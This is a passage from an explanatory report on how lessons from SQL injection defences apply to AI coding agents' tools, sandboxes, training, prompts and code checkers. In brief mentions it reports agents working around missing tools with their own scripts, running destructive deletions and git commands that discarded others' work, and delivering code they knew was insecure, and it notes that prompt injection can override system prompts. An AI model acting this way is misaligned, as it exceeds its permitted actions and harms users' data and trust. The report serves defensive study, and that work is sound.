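According to Kern, nobody has reported an SQL injection vulnerability for more than a decade in the hundreds of applications that use these libraries. This is a remarkable result, but Kern promotes the method, and Google's applications would probably have had fewer flaws than average anyway. Cross-site scripting, where Google used the same kind of types, provides a better comparison. Applications in one internal framework that had the types from the start received about a hundredth as many reports as Google applications without them, which had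 also gone through careful code review.

Other programming languages have been slower to adopt the idea. Python 3.11 added a type called `LiteralString` for text that a developer wrote, as a PHP proposal for a similar feature notes. An earlier proposal to give PHP a function that checks for such text needed a two-thirds majority and lost by 10 votes to 23, according to PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.1 RFC*.

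Kern acknowledges that a determined programmer could get around the method by storing every letter as a literal and using them to rebuild an outsider's text one character at a time. The result would pass as a `TrustedSqlString`. He says this isn't a problem in practice, because such code is so obviously wrong that a well-meaning developer wouldn't write it. He doesn't intend the method for untrusted programmers.

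That assumption is less safe for an agent. Bechard and colleagues' agents treated a missing tool on ServiceNow as an obstacle and worked around it by running their own scripts, though they weren't malicious. A default for agents has to hold even when the agent looks for another way.

### Where agents' tools fall on the scale

Agents complicate the scale because tool selection happens in two stages. A developer or user decides which tools the agent has, and the model then selects one to use at each step. A protection can be firm at one stage and optional at the other.

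| Agent or tool | Protection | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's shell tools for developers | A sandbox, which the documentation recommends | Opt-in at best |
| Codex | A sandbox and a review of risky actions, which users can turn off | Opt-out |
| A coding agent with file tools and a shell | Typed calls, if the model chooses them | Manual |
| mini-SWE-agent, which has only bash | No typed calls | None |
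| An agent with only narrow tools | Typed calls for everything | Always on for the model |

The shell tools for developers rate "opt-in at best" because the developer has to set up the sandbox. Once in place, it covers every later command. An agent without it works just as well in a demonstration, so the omission is easy to miss.

Typed file tools offered alongside a shell are like WordPress's `prepare` in that the safe method is optional. The model can delete a folder through a structured call, or it can write `rm -rf` and risk a quoting mistake. It has to choose correctly every time, and the 30 cases in Finifter and Wagner's study suggest that knowing the safe method doesn't guarantee using it. In Alier Forment and colleagues' comparison, agents likewise often used the command line when they were supposed to use MCP.

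An agent's typed tools can also have unsafe handlers. MCP requires tools to have schemas but relies on each server's developer to enforce them, and some don't. In practice, this makes schema checking closer to a manual protection than an always-on one.

Google's method would fit these handlers well. The `delete_directory` handler that joined a path into a shell command combines a fixed command with an outside value, as a web application does. A library for building MCP servers could accept only literal command text and take the values separately. The faulty handler would fail a check before anyone ran it. The template strings in *PEP 787* would allow much the same in Python. This method can't help with shell commands that the model writes itself.

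The clearest shift in coding agents' interfaces in 2025 was toward the shell, as mini-SWE-agent replaced SWE-agent's special commands with bash. That year, Anthropic and Cloudflare moved instead toward programs that call typed tools. Neither change was mainly about security. ORMs also spread partly because they were convenient, but the convenient choice happened to be the safe one. With agents, whether the convenient choice is safe depends on where the program runs and whether it can reach a shell.

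### Laravel's database tools

One structured default is emerging at Laravel, the company behind a popular PHP framework. Laravel wanted a support agent to answer customers' questions about their orders and subscriptions, so the agent needed access to the database. Its article on the project describes two designs.

In the first design, each kind of question has its own tool. The only important value the model chooses in the order tool is a status, such as "shipped". The application supplies the customer's identity when it creates the tool, so a hidden instruction in the conversation can't switch the tool to another customer's orders. The handler returns only selected columns and at most ten rows. Laravel also suggests using a read-only database connection, so that the database rejects any writes.

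This worked until there were about a dozen tools. The definitions took up much of the model's context, and the agent began to confuse the tools. It fetched invoices when it should have checked a subscription, and passed arguments that didn't exist. Customers also kept asking reasonable questions that nobody had written a tool for.

Laravel replaced the dozen tools with one that takes a table, a list of columns and a set of filters. The model never writes SQL. Each part of the request has its own check:

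| Part of the query | Protection |
|---|---|
| Table | An `enum` of approved tables in the schema |
| Columns | An allow-list in the handler |
| Comparison operators | An allow-list in the handler |
| Values | Binding, through PDO |
| Writing and deleting | A handler that only reads, and a read-only account |

This design applies nearly every defence from the history of SQL injection to an agent. The handler also hides the contents of columns whose names end in `_token`, `_secret`, `_password` or `_key`, in case a developer approves one by mistake. The agent can't easily combine tables or calculate totals in the database, so when a customer asked how much they had spent in three months, the agent fetched the invoices and added them up itself.

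The combined tool may do less than the individual tools to keep one customer's data from another. Laravel describes the security model for the individual tools as a fixed customer identity, and for the combined tool as allow-lists and a read-only connection. Those measures would not stop the model from reading another customer's invoices, since the invoices are in an approved table. In Laravel's examples, the agent itself filters by user. A developer who copies the design should have the handler add the customer's identity to every query, as the article recommends elsewhere.

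These limits always apply to the model, provided it has no other route to the database. Developers who use Laravel still have to add them by hand, because the article only gives instructions and each developer has to write the handler and its allow-lists. Laravel says it is exploring how to build the pattern into its software kit for agents, with the safeguards included. That would make the safeguards a default for database agents, as Active Record did for websites. The company doesn't report how often the agent answered correctly or whether it withstood attacks, so the example doesn't show how well the design works.

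### Could AI labs move faster than PHP did?

Companies that make coding agents could in some ways change defaults faster than PHP's developers could. Such a company controls the model's instructions, the harness and the tool definitions, so it can change all of them in one update. PHP's developers also had to wait for programmers to rewrite millions of old queries, while an agent writes new commands for every task and can use a new tool as soon as it is added to the harness.

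Google's experience with Android suggests that the safety of new code matters a lot, and almost every command an agent writes is new. Kern reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its developers began to prefer safer languages for new code while leaving most of the old code as it was.

Companies have already changed some defaults quickly after accidents, as OpenAI did with Codex's permissions and Railway with its undo period. Railway's customers got the change without rewriting anything. AI labs don't set all of an agent's defaults, since the services an agent uses, such as Railway, have their own.

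The labs have less control over software that other people build on their products. If a lab switches its model from writing a line of shell text to calling typed operations, a developer whose harness expects the text has to rewrite the handler. MCP servers resemble WordPress plugins in that thousands of independent authors maintain them, and a stricter protocol would break some of them. When OX Security asked Anthropic to change how MCP starts local servers, Anthropic declined.

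Models also tend to use older tools. PHP's developers worried about thousands of tutorials that taught the old MySQL functions. If Steinberger is right that models learned the shell from decades of manuals and tutorials, similar text now leads them to use bash. A lab can train a model on new tools, which is easier than correcting every tutorial, but it has to do so for each tool it wants the model to use by default.

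Users can also turn off safe defaults. Most of the people affected by the Codex deletions had disabled its protections, much as the small Rails team overrode the new check. An agent that keeps stopping for permission gives users a reason to disable them. Google provided safe functions for almost everything and sent the few exceptions to an expert. A coding agent that asks before each shell command leaves many such decisions to its user, who may not know what `find -exec` does and wants the task finished.

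If only one lab restricts its agent, it also risks losing users to competitors, because agents can finish more tasks with a shell. PHP faced less of this risk because programmers lost almost no capability by using prepared statements.

The labs could, however, learn from exceptions as Google did, by looking at what agents use the shell for and building typed tools for the most frequent or dangerous purposes. Bechard and colleagues' `api_call` tool, for instance, took over work that an agent with a shell did almost entirely through `curl`. Deletion is another candidate. A harness could refuse `rm` and point the model to a deletion tool that checks the path and keeps the files for two days. The model could still delete files with a Python script, so the harness would need a sandbox as well. But the commands that emptied the Mythic Society's disk and Matt Shumer's home directory both used `rm`,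 and an error message might have prevented both losses.

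## Did teaching developers work, and can models be taught instead?

For much of the 2000s, security organisations tried to reduce SQL injection by teaching programmers about it. Many programmers learned to recognise the flaw, but in one experiment about a third of reviewers still missed it. Language models now usually write safe SQL even when nobody asks them to. It is less certain that they handle shell commands as safely.

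### What the campaigns asked of developers

In 2003, OWASP published its first Top 10, a list of the most serious risks to web applications for developers to learn and look for in their own work. MITRE's CWE catalogue is closer to a reference book, with examples of faulty code and advice on avoiding each flaw. Secure-coding courses take more of a developer's time and often walk students through an attack before explaining the fix. A warning in a library's documentation takes the least time, but it helps only if the programmer reads it before calling the function.

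*Empowering Software Engineers to Design More Secure Web Applications* (Groner, Svensson and colleagues, 2026) calls OWASP the industry's gold standard, but complains that it mostly lists vulnerabilities without concrete steps for mitigating them. This is a little unfair, because OWASP also publishes guides to finding and preventing particular flaws. The paper also cites a study of eight organisations in which workshops about possible threats significantly improved development teams' security practices, even without help from specialists. However, better practices don't necessarily mean fewer flaws.

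### A test of code reviewers

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether programmers notice SQL injection more readily than a less well-known flaw. Its 146 participants, most of them working developers, reviewed a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change concatenated an employee's ID into an SQL query. For the other 66, it used an amount without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

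The researchers didn't mention security until after the first review. They then warned the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked amount (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
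| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that developers were seven times more likely to detect SQL injection, but this is a ratio of odds:

```
(52 / 28) / (14 / 52) ≈ 6.9
```

The share of reviewers who found it was about three times as high.

Awareness campaigns probably helped. Reviewers who spotted the SQL injection often said that it was a common flaw and easy to notice, and one mentioned its high place in the OWASP Top 10. But a query joined from pieces of text is also easier to see than a missing check, because the whole mistake is in one statement. To notice the missing check, a reviewer has to think about which amounts make sense. The experiment can't separate the effect of the flaw being well known from the effect of it being easy to see.

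The evidence on courses is mixed. Among reviewers of the SQL injection version, those who had taken a security course were more likely to find the flaw. In a regression that covered both groups and controlled for other factors, courses had no significant effect. Reviewers did better if they often reviewed code or thought about vulnerabilities while programming. If courses work by encouraging people to think about vulnerabilities, controlling for that habit would hide some of their benefit. The regression also had more than twenty variables for 146 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

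Of the 28 reviewers who first missed the SQL injection, 13 found it after a warning that didn't name it. They evidently knew about the flaw but weren't looking for it, much as the teams in the 2007 programming contest forgot protections they had used elsewhere. Most said they needed a reminder to focus on security.

### Tutorials that taught the flaw

Programmers also learn from tutorials, and some popular ones taught the unsafe method. For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017), Unruh, Shastry and colleagues ran six Google searches that a beginner might make, such as "php search form", and read the first five results of each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code, and six of those were open to SQL injection.

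The researchers then looked for the same code in real projects. They turned each vulnerable example into a pattern based on its parse tree, which would still match a copy if a programmer had renamed the variables consistently. They searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub, found 820 matches, and confirmed by hand that 117 were vulnerable. About 80% of these were SQL injection vulnerabilities.

Eight of the flaws were copies from a single tutorial. The other 109 resembled tutorial code, but programmers may have written them independently, because joining a variable into a query is an obvious way to build one. The study therefore shows that programmers copied flaws from tutorials, but not that tutorials caused a large share of them.

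More recent examples online have security problems too. *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026) examined code from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and reports a security violation rate of 29% for SQL, 12% for JavaScript and 8% for Python.

### Did education create the demand for safe frameworks?

A defender of education could reply that its main effect was indirect. Somebody had to understand SQL injection to argue for removing PHP's old MySQL functions, or to make Rails reject raw SQL in `pluck`. Programmers who had heard of the flaw may also have been more willing to choose a safe library despite the extra work.

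Unruh and colleagues' data fit this explanation. They found about two vulnerabilities per 1,000 GitHub projects with fewer than ten stars, but only 0.3 per 1,000 projects with ten or more. The better-known projects widely used PDO and MySQLi, the PHP libraries that support prepared statements. But such projects also tend to have more contributors, who might have switched to newer libraries for other reasons.

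The reply is plausible because it doesn't require most programmers to have learned anything. A few library maintainers could put what they knew into code, which protected programmers who had never taken a course. But this can't fully explain the decline, because programmers also adopted ORMs to save work. Nor does it show that awareness alone would be enough, given how many simple flaws remained in 2009.

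### SQL injection in code that models write

A language model learns from both warnings about SQL injection and examples of vulnerable code. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) compared Stack Overflow answers with code from nine open-weight models. For database tasks, 88% of the models' samples used parameterized queries, compared with 50% of the human answers. None of the models' samples joined text into SQL, while 12% of the human answers did. The human sample was very small and may have included old answers.

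The models did worse when the task was to run a shell command containing a user's input. Five of their 12 samples used `shell=True`, compared with one of the seven human answers. With so few samples, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. `shell=True` is not always exploitable, but it is the same risky setting that appears in faulty handlers.

Security companies' tests of coding agents also suggest that models have mostly learned to avoid SQL injection. According to SecurityWeek, Tenzai had five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, build the same three applications. The 15 resulting applications contained 69 vulnerabilities but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting. A talk abstract from AppSec Day Israel (2026), which may describe the same test, says the agents consistently used parameterized queries. They often failed to clean up text before displaying it,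 but their frameworks prevented cross-site scripting anyway. They struggled most with rules about who may see or do what, which no library solves in general.

Older models made more mistakes with SQL. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, tested seven tools from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3 on 81 Python tasks that invite security flaws:

| Type of flaw | Number found in 567 programs |
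|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive information | 381 |
| Poorly protected passwords and other credentials | 210 |
| Unrestricted file upload | 130 |
| SQL injection | 51 |
| OS command injection | 3 |
| All types, including others | 995 |

SQL injection made up about 5% of the flaws. Even that may be too high, because GPT-4o judged this category and some of the code it flagged seems to have used parameters. The low count for command injection is not reassuring, since only three of the 81 tasks were designed to invite it.

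The tasks in such tests also make flaws look more common than they are in ordinary code. In Morkonda and colleagues' test, at least 73% of the programs from each tool had a flaw. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) instead scanned 7,117 files on GitHub whose comments credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, and detected a weakness in 12%. People may have corrected some of those files before publishing them, and the scanner would have missed some flaws.

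AI-written code looks less secure in complete applications than in single files. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 public web applications built almost entirely with AI agents and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the applications. Injection accounted for 17% of the total, but the share that was SQL injection is probably much smaller, because the category includes cross-site scripting and nearly half of the injection flaws were in code that runs in the browser.

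Models can still write unsafe SQL, especially when editing an existing project. *A.S.E* (2025) describes a task on which one model parameterized the query, while another wrote working code that concatenated the user's text into it.

Less famous flaws remain common even in code from new models. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 380,800 programs from 32 models against ordinary tests and attacks. One of the worst results was for log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by including a line break in their input. Removing line breaks prevents this, but almost all the working code from nearly every model was vulnerable. As with the human reviewers, the models may do better with SQL injection because so many people have written about it.

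### Training a model

Training changes the model itself, so the model can follow a good habit without being reminded. Training also improves the code of everyone who uses the new version, whereas teaching a programmer to use placeholders improves only that programmer's code.

Santos de Moura and colleagues' results show how much can change between versions. They measure the gap between working code and secure code:

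```
gap = share of programs that work − share that work and resist the attack
```

For OpenAI's largest models, the gap fell from 30 percentage points with GPT-4o to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The study doesn't show whether security training caused the drop.

Mistakes can reach every copy of a model too. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, for most of the 16 weaknesses the models handled worst. A company that upgraded could have lost protection without changing any of its own code.

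Models can learn to reason about security without losing much of their programming ability. *SecPI* (2026) trained models to do this, and their scores on a general coding test changed by only a few points. They also had the best ratio of secure to working code on a test that requires complete web backends. But few of the backends both worked and were secure, which *SecPI* attributes mainly to how much the test differed from the training tasks.

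Good training also requires a reliable way to judge the model's answers. In *AuraForge* (2026), agents had to fix a real SQL injection flaw in NocoBase, a tool for building applications without code. Four solutions parameterized the query in different ways, and all stopped the attack. A test that checked for the SQL from the official fix rejected all four, while a test that tried the attack accepted them. Training on the first test would have penalised safe code.

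A lab could use similar tests to teach a model to write safer shell commands. It could create directories with spaces, quotation marks or leading dashes in their names, ask the model to delete one, and check that nothing else was deleted. These tests would also reward the model for choosing a structured deletion tool over `rm`.

But a habit gives no guarantee. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 commands, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one in 1,000 commands is:

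```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%
```

An attacker can also keep rephrasing a request until the habit fails, as researchers did when they attacked context-sync. If the handler had used an argument array, no wording would have made a shell parse the path.

### Instructing a model

A developer can change a system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness sends with each request, much faster than a lab can retrain a model. Deng and colleagues tested how much instructions help. They took 70 flaws from the applications they had audited, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each task three times under eight conditions, including these:

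| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short request | 25.7% |
| Same request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 11.9% |
| Request to review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Every task had already produced a flaw once, so these percentages don't describe programming in general. But the comparison shows that a few words can more than halve the number of flaws, and that a longer prompt can do harm. Deng and colleagues think that the agent followed detailed requests too literally and relied less on its own judgment about security.

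Instructions may help more if they name the flaw to avoid. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a consensus that such instructions work better than general advice to write secure code, and cites one method that reduced vulnerabilities by 94.5% on a standard set of tasks. Researchers know which flaw each of these tasks is likely to produce, but a developer usually doesn't know what an agent will get wrong. Shell commands are an easier case because every agent with a shell needs the same advice about quoting.

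*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that a simple security instruction made a model's code safer with little effect on whether it worked. Adding guidance looked up for each task improved security further, but sometimes led the model to stray from what the code was supposed to do.

Even a model that recognises a danger may not act on it. Deng and colleagues found that in 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. Results also varied by chance. In 22% of the cases, three runs with the same project and instructions produced both safe and unsafe outcomes.

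An attacker can also try to override the system prompt through prompt injection.

### Teaching the people who build handlers

Handler authors are in a similar position to the people who wrote database libraries. If they learn to pass values without a shell and to reject unexpected options, every agent that uses their tool benefits. But teaching them is difficult because thousands of independent developers write MCP servers, many of them probably with coding agents.

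Those agents tend to follow the examples they are given. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested code that loads YAML, a text format for settings that attackers can abuse to run commands. In Python, the task supplied an unsafe loader and most samples used it, so 80% of the working code was vulnerable. In JavaScript, the loader was safe by default and none of the working code was vulnerable. The researchers recommend including safe functions in the material given to a model.

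The example code for building an MCP server could therefore teach both people and models. If it started programs from an argument array and showed where to put the double dash, a developer or an agent that copied it would get a safer handler without having to know about command injection.

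## What did scanners and code checkers contribute, and what could they check in agents?

A third of the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment missed the SQL injection on their first reading. A program that checks code needs no reminder to look for it. Researchers and security companies built four main kinds of tool against SQL injection:

| Tool | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
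| Static analysis | Source code | Data it can't follow, such as query text loaded from a file |
| Black-box scanner | A running application's responses | Pages it can't reach |
| Web application firewall | Incoming requests | Attacks in a disguised form |
| Run-time query check | Each finished query | Attacks with the same structure as a legitimate query |

### Tracing input to the database

Taint analysis is the kind of static analysis best suited to injection. It follows data from a source, where outside input enters the program, to a sink, a function where that input could do harm. Here is a short example:

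```
1  name = request.get("name")
2  query = "SELECT info FROM users WHERE login='"
3  query = query + name + "'"
4  log("Looking up a user")
5  database.execute(query)
```

Line 1 is a source, so the checker marks `name` as tainted. The text in line 2 is constant, so it is clean. Line 3 joins the two, which makes `query` tainted. Line 4 changes nothing. Line 5 is a sink, and because tainted text reaches it, the checker reports the path from line 1 through line 3 to line 5. The checker does this without running the program. If the developer had used a placeholder, the query text would have stayed clean and the checker would have reported nothing.

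The checker depends on lists of sources, sinks and functions that make a value safe. If its developers treat the database as a trusted source, it will miss the injection by the user who registered as `admin'--` and later changed their password. It can also raise false alarms, for example if the program compares `name` with a list of permitted values before line 3 and the checker doesn't recognise the comparison. Simple pattern searches do worse. Kraishan's, for example, raised many false alarms in MCP servers.

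Early static tools also covered only part of the problem. *AMNESIA*, by Halfond and Orso, describes a 2004 tool that could detect only conditions that are always true, such as `'x'='x'`.

A program can also track taint while it runs. Halfond (2006) illustrates this with a login query. A checker in front of the database allows the name `doe` but blocks `admin'--`, because that input's outside characters have become a closing quotation mark and a comment. This method follows the data's actual path, so it involves less guesswork. But two early versions for PHP required a modified PHP interpreter, which many website owners could not install on a rented server.

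### Testing from the outside

A black-box scanner sends attack strings to a running application and looks for signs of success, such as a database error or a delayed response. It doesn't need the source code and works with any programming language, but it can test only the pages it reaches.

Halfond and Orso met this limit in their own experiment. They tested only 56 of the 218 servlets, the components that handle requests, in their seven Java applications. Many of the others responded only when a user's session was in a particular state, which was difficult to recreate automatically. It is difficult for a scanner to reach a refund form for the same reason if the form appears only after a customer has paid for an order and returned it.

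Attackers can automate the same procedure with free programs such as sqlmap, first released in 2006, which find vulnerable parameters and then extract the contents of the database. Attackers who use these programs need little knowledge of SQL and can try many sites in a day, so owners of small websites can no longer rely on obscurity for protection.

### Filtering requests

An ordinary network firewall doesn't stop SQL injection, because the attack arrives through the same port as legitimate web traffic. A web application firewall reads the requests and blocks those that resemble attacks. Its main advantage is that it can protect an application that nobody can fix, or that nobody has fixed yet.

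But the firewall checks the input without the query that will contain it. The apostrophe in "O'Brien", for example, is harmless in a parameterized query but breaks a concatenated one. Halfond and Orso note that filters for SQL keywords block innocent text, because people often write "from", "or" and "and", and that attackers can disguise the same keywords in another encoding. Administrators can write a separate rule for each field, but then they have to find every field and get every rule right.

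### Comparing each query with the code

AMNESIA, which Halfond and Orso published in 2005, compares the finished query with the queries that the application's code could legitimately produce:

1. It finds every place in the code that sends a query to the database.
2. For each place, it works out from the source code which queries are possible, leaving a blank wherever outside input goes.
3. It inserts a check before each of these places.
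4. While the application runs, the check parses each query as the database would, and blocks it if it fits none of the patterns.

Their example page looks up a user, or the guest account if the visitor left a field empty. Its code can produce two patterns:

```
SELECT info FROM users WHERE login = 'guest'
SELECT info FROM users WHERE login = [value] AND pass = [value]
```

If an attacker enters `' OR 1=1 --` as the login name, the query has an empty login name followed by OR. The second pattern allows only AND at that point, so AMNESIA blocks the query.

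To test AMNESIA, a student who didn't know how it worked collected 30 attack strings and tried them on the seven applications. The applications' own input checks stopped 5,812 attempts, about 80%. AMNESIA stopped all 1,470 that got past those checks. It also allowed all 3,500 legitimate requests and added 10 to 40 milliseconds to each.

The perfect score comes from a test in which the student left out attacks that store hostile text for later use and attacks that rely on information revealed in error messages. AMNESIA can also miss an attack that fits a legitimate pattern. For instance, if the code adds search conditions in a loop, an attacker can add one more condition of the same kind. The tool also can't build its patterns if the application keeps its query text in a separate file.

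Dennis and colleagues found that run-time detection never became widespread despite such results. A team that could install AMNESIA had the source code, so it could often replace the vulnerable queries with parameterized ones instead.

### Why SQL injection was easy to check for

The seven applications contained about 67,000 lines of code but only 271 places that sent a query to the database, or about one in every 250 lines. A checker could therefore focus on a few functions. An injection flaw usually appears as a variable joined to query text, and the fix is nearly always a placeholder. A checker has none of these advantages when looking for a missing owner check on an invoice. The faulty query looks like any other, and the checker would need rules for who may see which invoices.

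There is little evidence that scanning alone made SQL injection rarer. Veracode's customers paid for scans, yet the share of their applications with the flaw did not fall in 2011 and 2012. Scans may still have helped individual customers, since new applications with the flaw could have replaced the repaired ones in the statistics.

Checking new code before developers merge it should work better than checking it afterward, because the author still remembers the code and nobody depends on it yet. For SQL injection, the best evidence of this is Google's compile-time rule, but Google changed its libraries at the same time, so the benefit did not come from checking alone.

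The timing and strictness of a check matter for other flaws too. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes years of memory errors in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. The developers ran their tests with a memory-error detector on every commit and tested Bun with random inputs around the clock, but new errors kept appearing. A test can detect only the errors it triggers. Sumner moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust partly because Rust's compiler rejects many such errors before the program can run.

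### Checking handlers and calls

The same kind of checker could catch the faulty `delete_directory` handler, which joined a path into a shell command. It would treat the tool's arguments as the source and a call to `subprocess.run` with `shell=True` as the sink. The standard repair is to pass the command as an argument array. A rule like Google's would be simpler to check, but it would sometimes reject safe code.

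Argument injection is harder to detect, because the checker needs separate rules for each program's options.

A schema validator can reject malformed calls before they reach the handler. This takes almost no time and requires no judgment about what the call was meant to do, but it can't catch a wrong value that fits the schema.

Neither check helps with a tool that exists to run shell commands. Suppose a developer applied AMNESIA's method to an agent's shell tool. The only relevant code is this:

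```
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

AMNESIA works because a web application's source code contains the structure of every query the developer wanted. For an agent with a shell, the template for legitimate commands would be a single blank, which any command fits. Information about which commands are legitimate has to come from somewhere else, such as the user's request. The plan-then-execute pattern takes a similar approach.

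### Predicting what a shell command will do

A harness could instead try to predict a command's effects before running it, but the command's text often isn't enough to do this. In `rm -rf cache/*`, the directory that `cache` refers to depends on the shell's current directory, and it may be a link to a folder elsewhere. An alias can make `rm` run a different command, and a script can start programs that the line doesn't mention. Lists of permitted commands have proved unreliable for much the same reasons.

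Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, nevertheless show that a checker can find many accidents in advance. Their system, SaSh, simulates a script with symbols in place of unknown values and keeps a model of the file system. One of their examples is a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a video game store:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
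...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is supposed to store the path to Steam's directory. If `cd` fails, `STEAMROOT` is empty, and the last line deletes everything the user can delete. The command that deleted the Mythic Society's records had the same flaw. SaSh follows both outcomes of `cd` and finds the flaw in 4.8 seconds, although the two commands are 342 lines apart.

The researchers compared SaSh with ShellCheck, the standard checker for shell scripts, on 61 real programs with 116 known bugs. ShellCheck looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text. The researchers also rewrote the code containing the 42 bugs ShellCheck had found, so that it looked different but did the same thing.

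| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found, out of 116 | 115 | 42 |
| Rewritten bugs found, out of 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Bugs still reported after a fix | 0 | 7 |

SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including the machine-learning library PyTorch. However, these results concern scripts that people wrote, and SaSh makes two assumptions that suit accidents better than attacks. It assumes that a command succeeds unless the script tests for failure, and that nobody runs the script with malicious input. Without these assumptions, it would warn about nearly every use of `rm`, but they leave out the case of an agent influenced by prompt injection.

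The one bug SaSh missed depended on what the developer intended. A Debian installation script was supposed to print a list of packages but then deleted the directory the user had named. Deleting a directory the user names is normally correct, so SaSh did not report it. A checker would have the same problem with an agent that deletes the wrong project using a clear command.

SaSh also needs a description of what each command does to the file system. *Caruca* (2025) produces these descriptions automatically by running a command and recording its requests to the operating system and the state of the files before and after. This could cover many common programs, but an agent can also write a new Python script and run it before any description of it exists.

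### A precedent from server administration

System administrators have had the choice between typed operations and shell strings for years. Puppet, a program for configuring servers, lets them describe the desired state of a file, a package or a user account. It also has an `exec` operation that runs any shell command. Both of these remove the same directory:

```
file { '/srv/old build': ensure => absent, force => true }
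exec { "rm -rf '/srv/old build'": path => '/bin' }
```

*Rehearsal* (2015), a tool that verifies Puppet configurations, can model operations whose effects are well defined. Its main limitation is shell scripts, which can do anything to the file system. The paper describes such scripts as often bad practice but sometimes necessary, for example to install software that has no official package.

Typed operations can have hidden effects as well. *Rehearsal* assumes that installing a package creates only the files listed for it, but many packages then run a script that creates more. A checker for agents' tools would have the same weakness. It could analyze a call to `delete_directory` from its name and arguments only if the handler matched the tool's description.

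### Is it now cheap to convert old code?

SQL injection survived partly because old code was expensive to change. In *Preventing SQL Injection Attacks Using AMNESIA*, Halfond and Orso considered safer coding effective in principle but prone to human error and expensive to apply to large existing programs. AMNESIA was attractive because it left those programs mostly unchanged.

Agents have made such changes much cheaper. Sumner's port of Bun converted 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

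He first worked with Claude to develop rules for translating Zig into Rust, and tried them on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others checked it for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The agents divided up the roughly 16,000 errors the compiler found, then fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on every platform.

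The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. If we apply the same price per line to the average MCP repair in Shi and colleagues' study, which changed 204 lines, we get:

```
$165,000 / 535,496 lines ≈ $0.31 per line
204 lines × $0.31 ≈ $63
```

This is only a rough guide, because Sumner could spread his preparation over half a million lines, far more than a small project has. But most companies could afford to repair a handler even at several times the price.

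Tests may be a bigger obstacle than price. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a function call was inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the call stopped running and a development feature broke.

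Converting shell commands carries a similar risk. Suppose a handler runs `rm -rf build/*` through a shell, and an agent converts it to this:

```
subprocess.run(["rm", "-rf", "build/*"])
```

Without a shell, nothing expands the asterisk, so `rm` looks for a file literally named `*`. The `-f` option suppresses the error when no such file exists. The new handler is safe from command injection but no longer deletes anything. A test that checks the directory afterwards would catch this, but small MCP servers are unlikely to have a test suite like Bun's. An agent could write the tests first, though it might treat some of the old handler's mistakes as intended behaviour.

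Sumner's agents also caused trouble with their own shell commands. Soon after the main translation began, several ran git commands that set aside or discarded changes while others were working in the same folder. Sumner told them not to use such commands. For tests that could exhaust the machine's memory, he decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and used operating-system limits, although the machine still crashed several times.

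Agents can also prove properties of existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). Such work used to take experts years. The proofs show, for example, that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Safety against command injection is a different property, but these results suggest that proofs about handlers are achievable.

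Somebody still has to state what the proof should establish. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying the right property and modelling the program accurately. They work for a company that sells verification, but the mistakes in handlers support their point. "No argument can change the structure of a command" is a useful property that applies to nearly every handler, so a library's developers could state it once, but they couldn't do the same for "The tool deletes only what the user wanted" because it has no such general form.

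Replacing a command-line program with typed operations takes more design work than porting it. When Sumner ported Bun, he kept its behaviour the same, so most users of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, barely noticed. A developer designing typed operations has to decide which ones to offer and what each may do. Existing scripts depend on the old commands, so the developer will probably keep both versions, as Poehnelt did with the program for Google's office applications. An agent with a shell can then still use the old commands.

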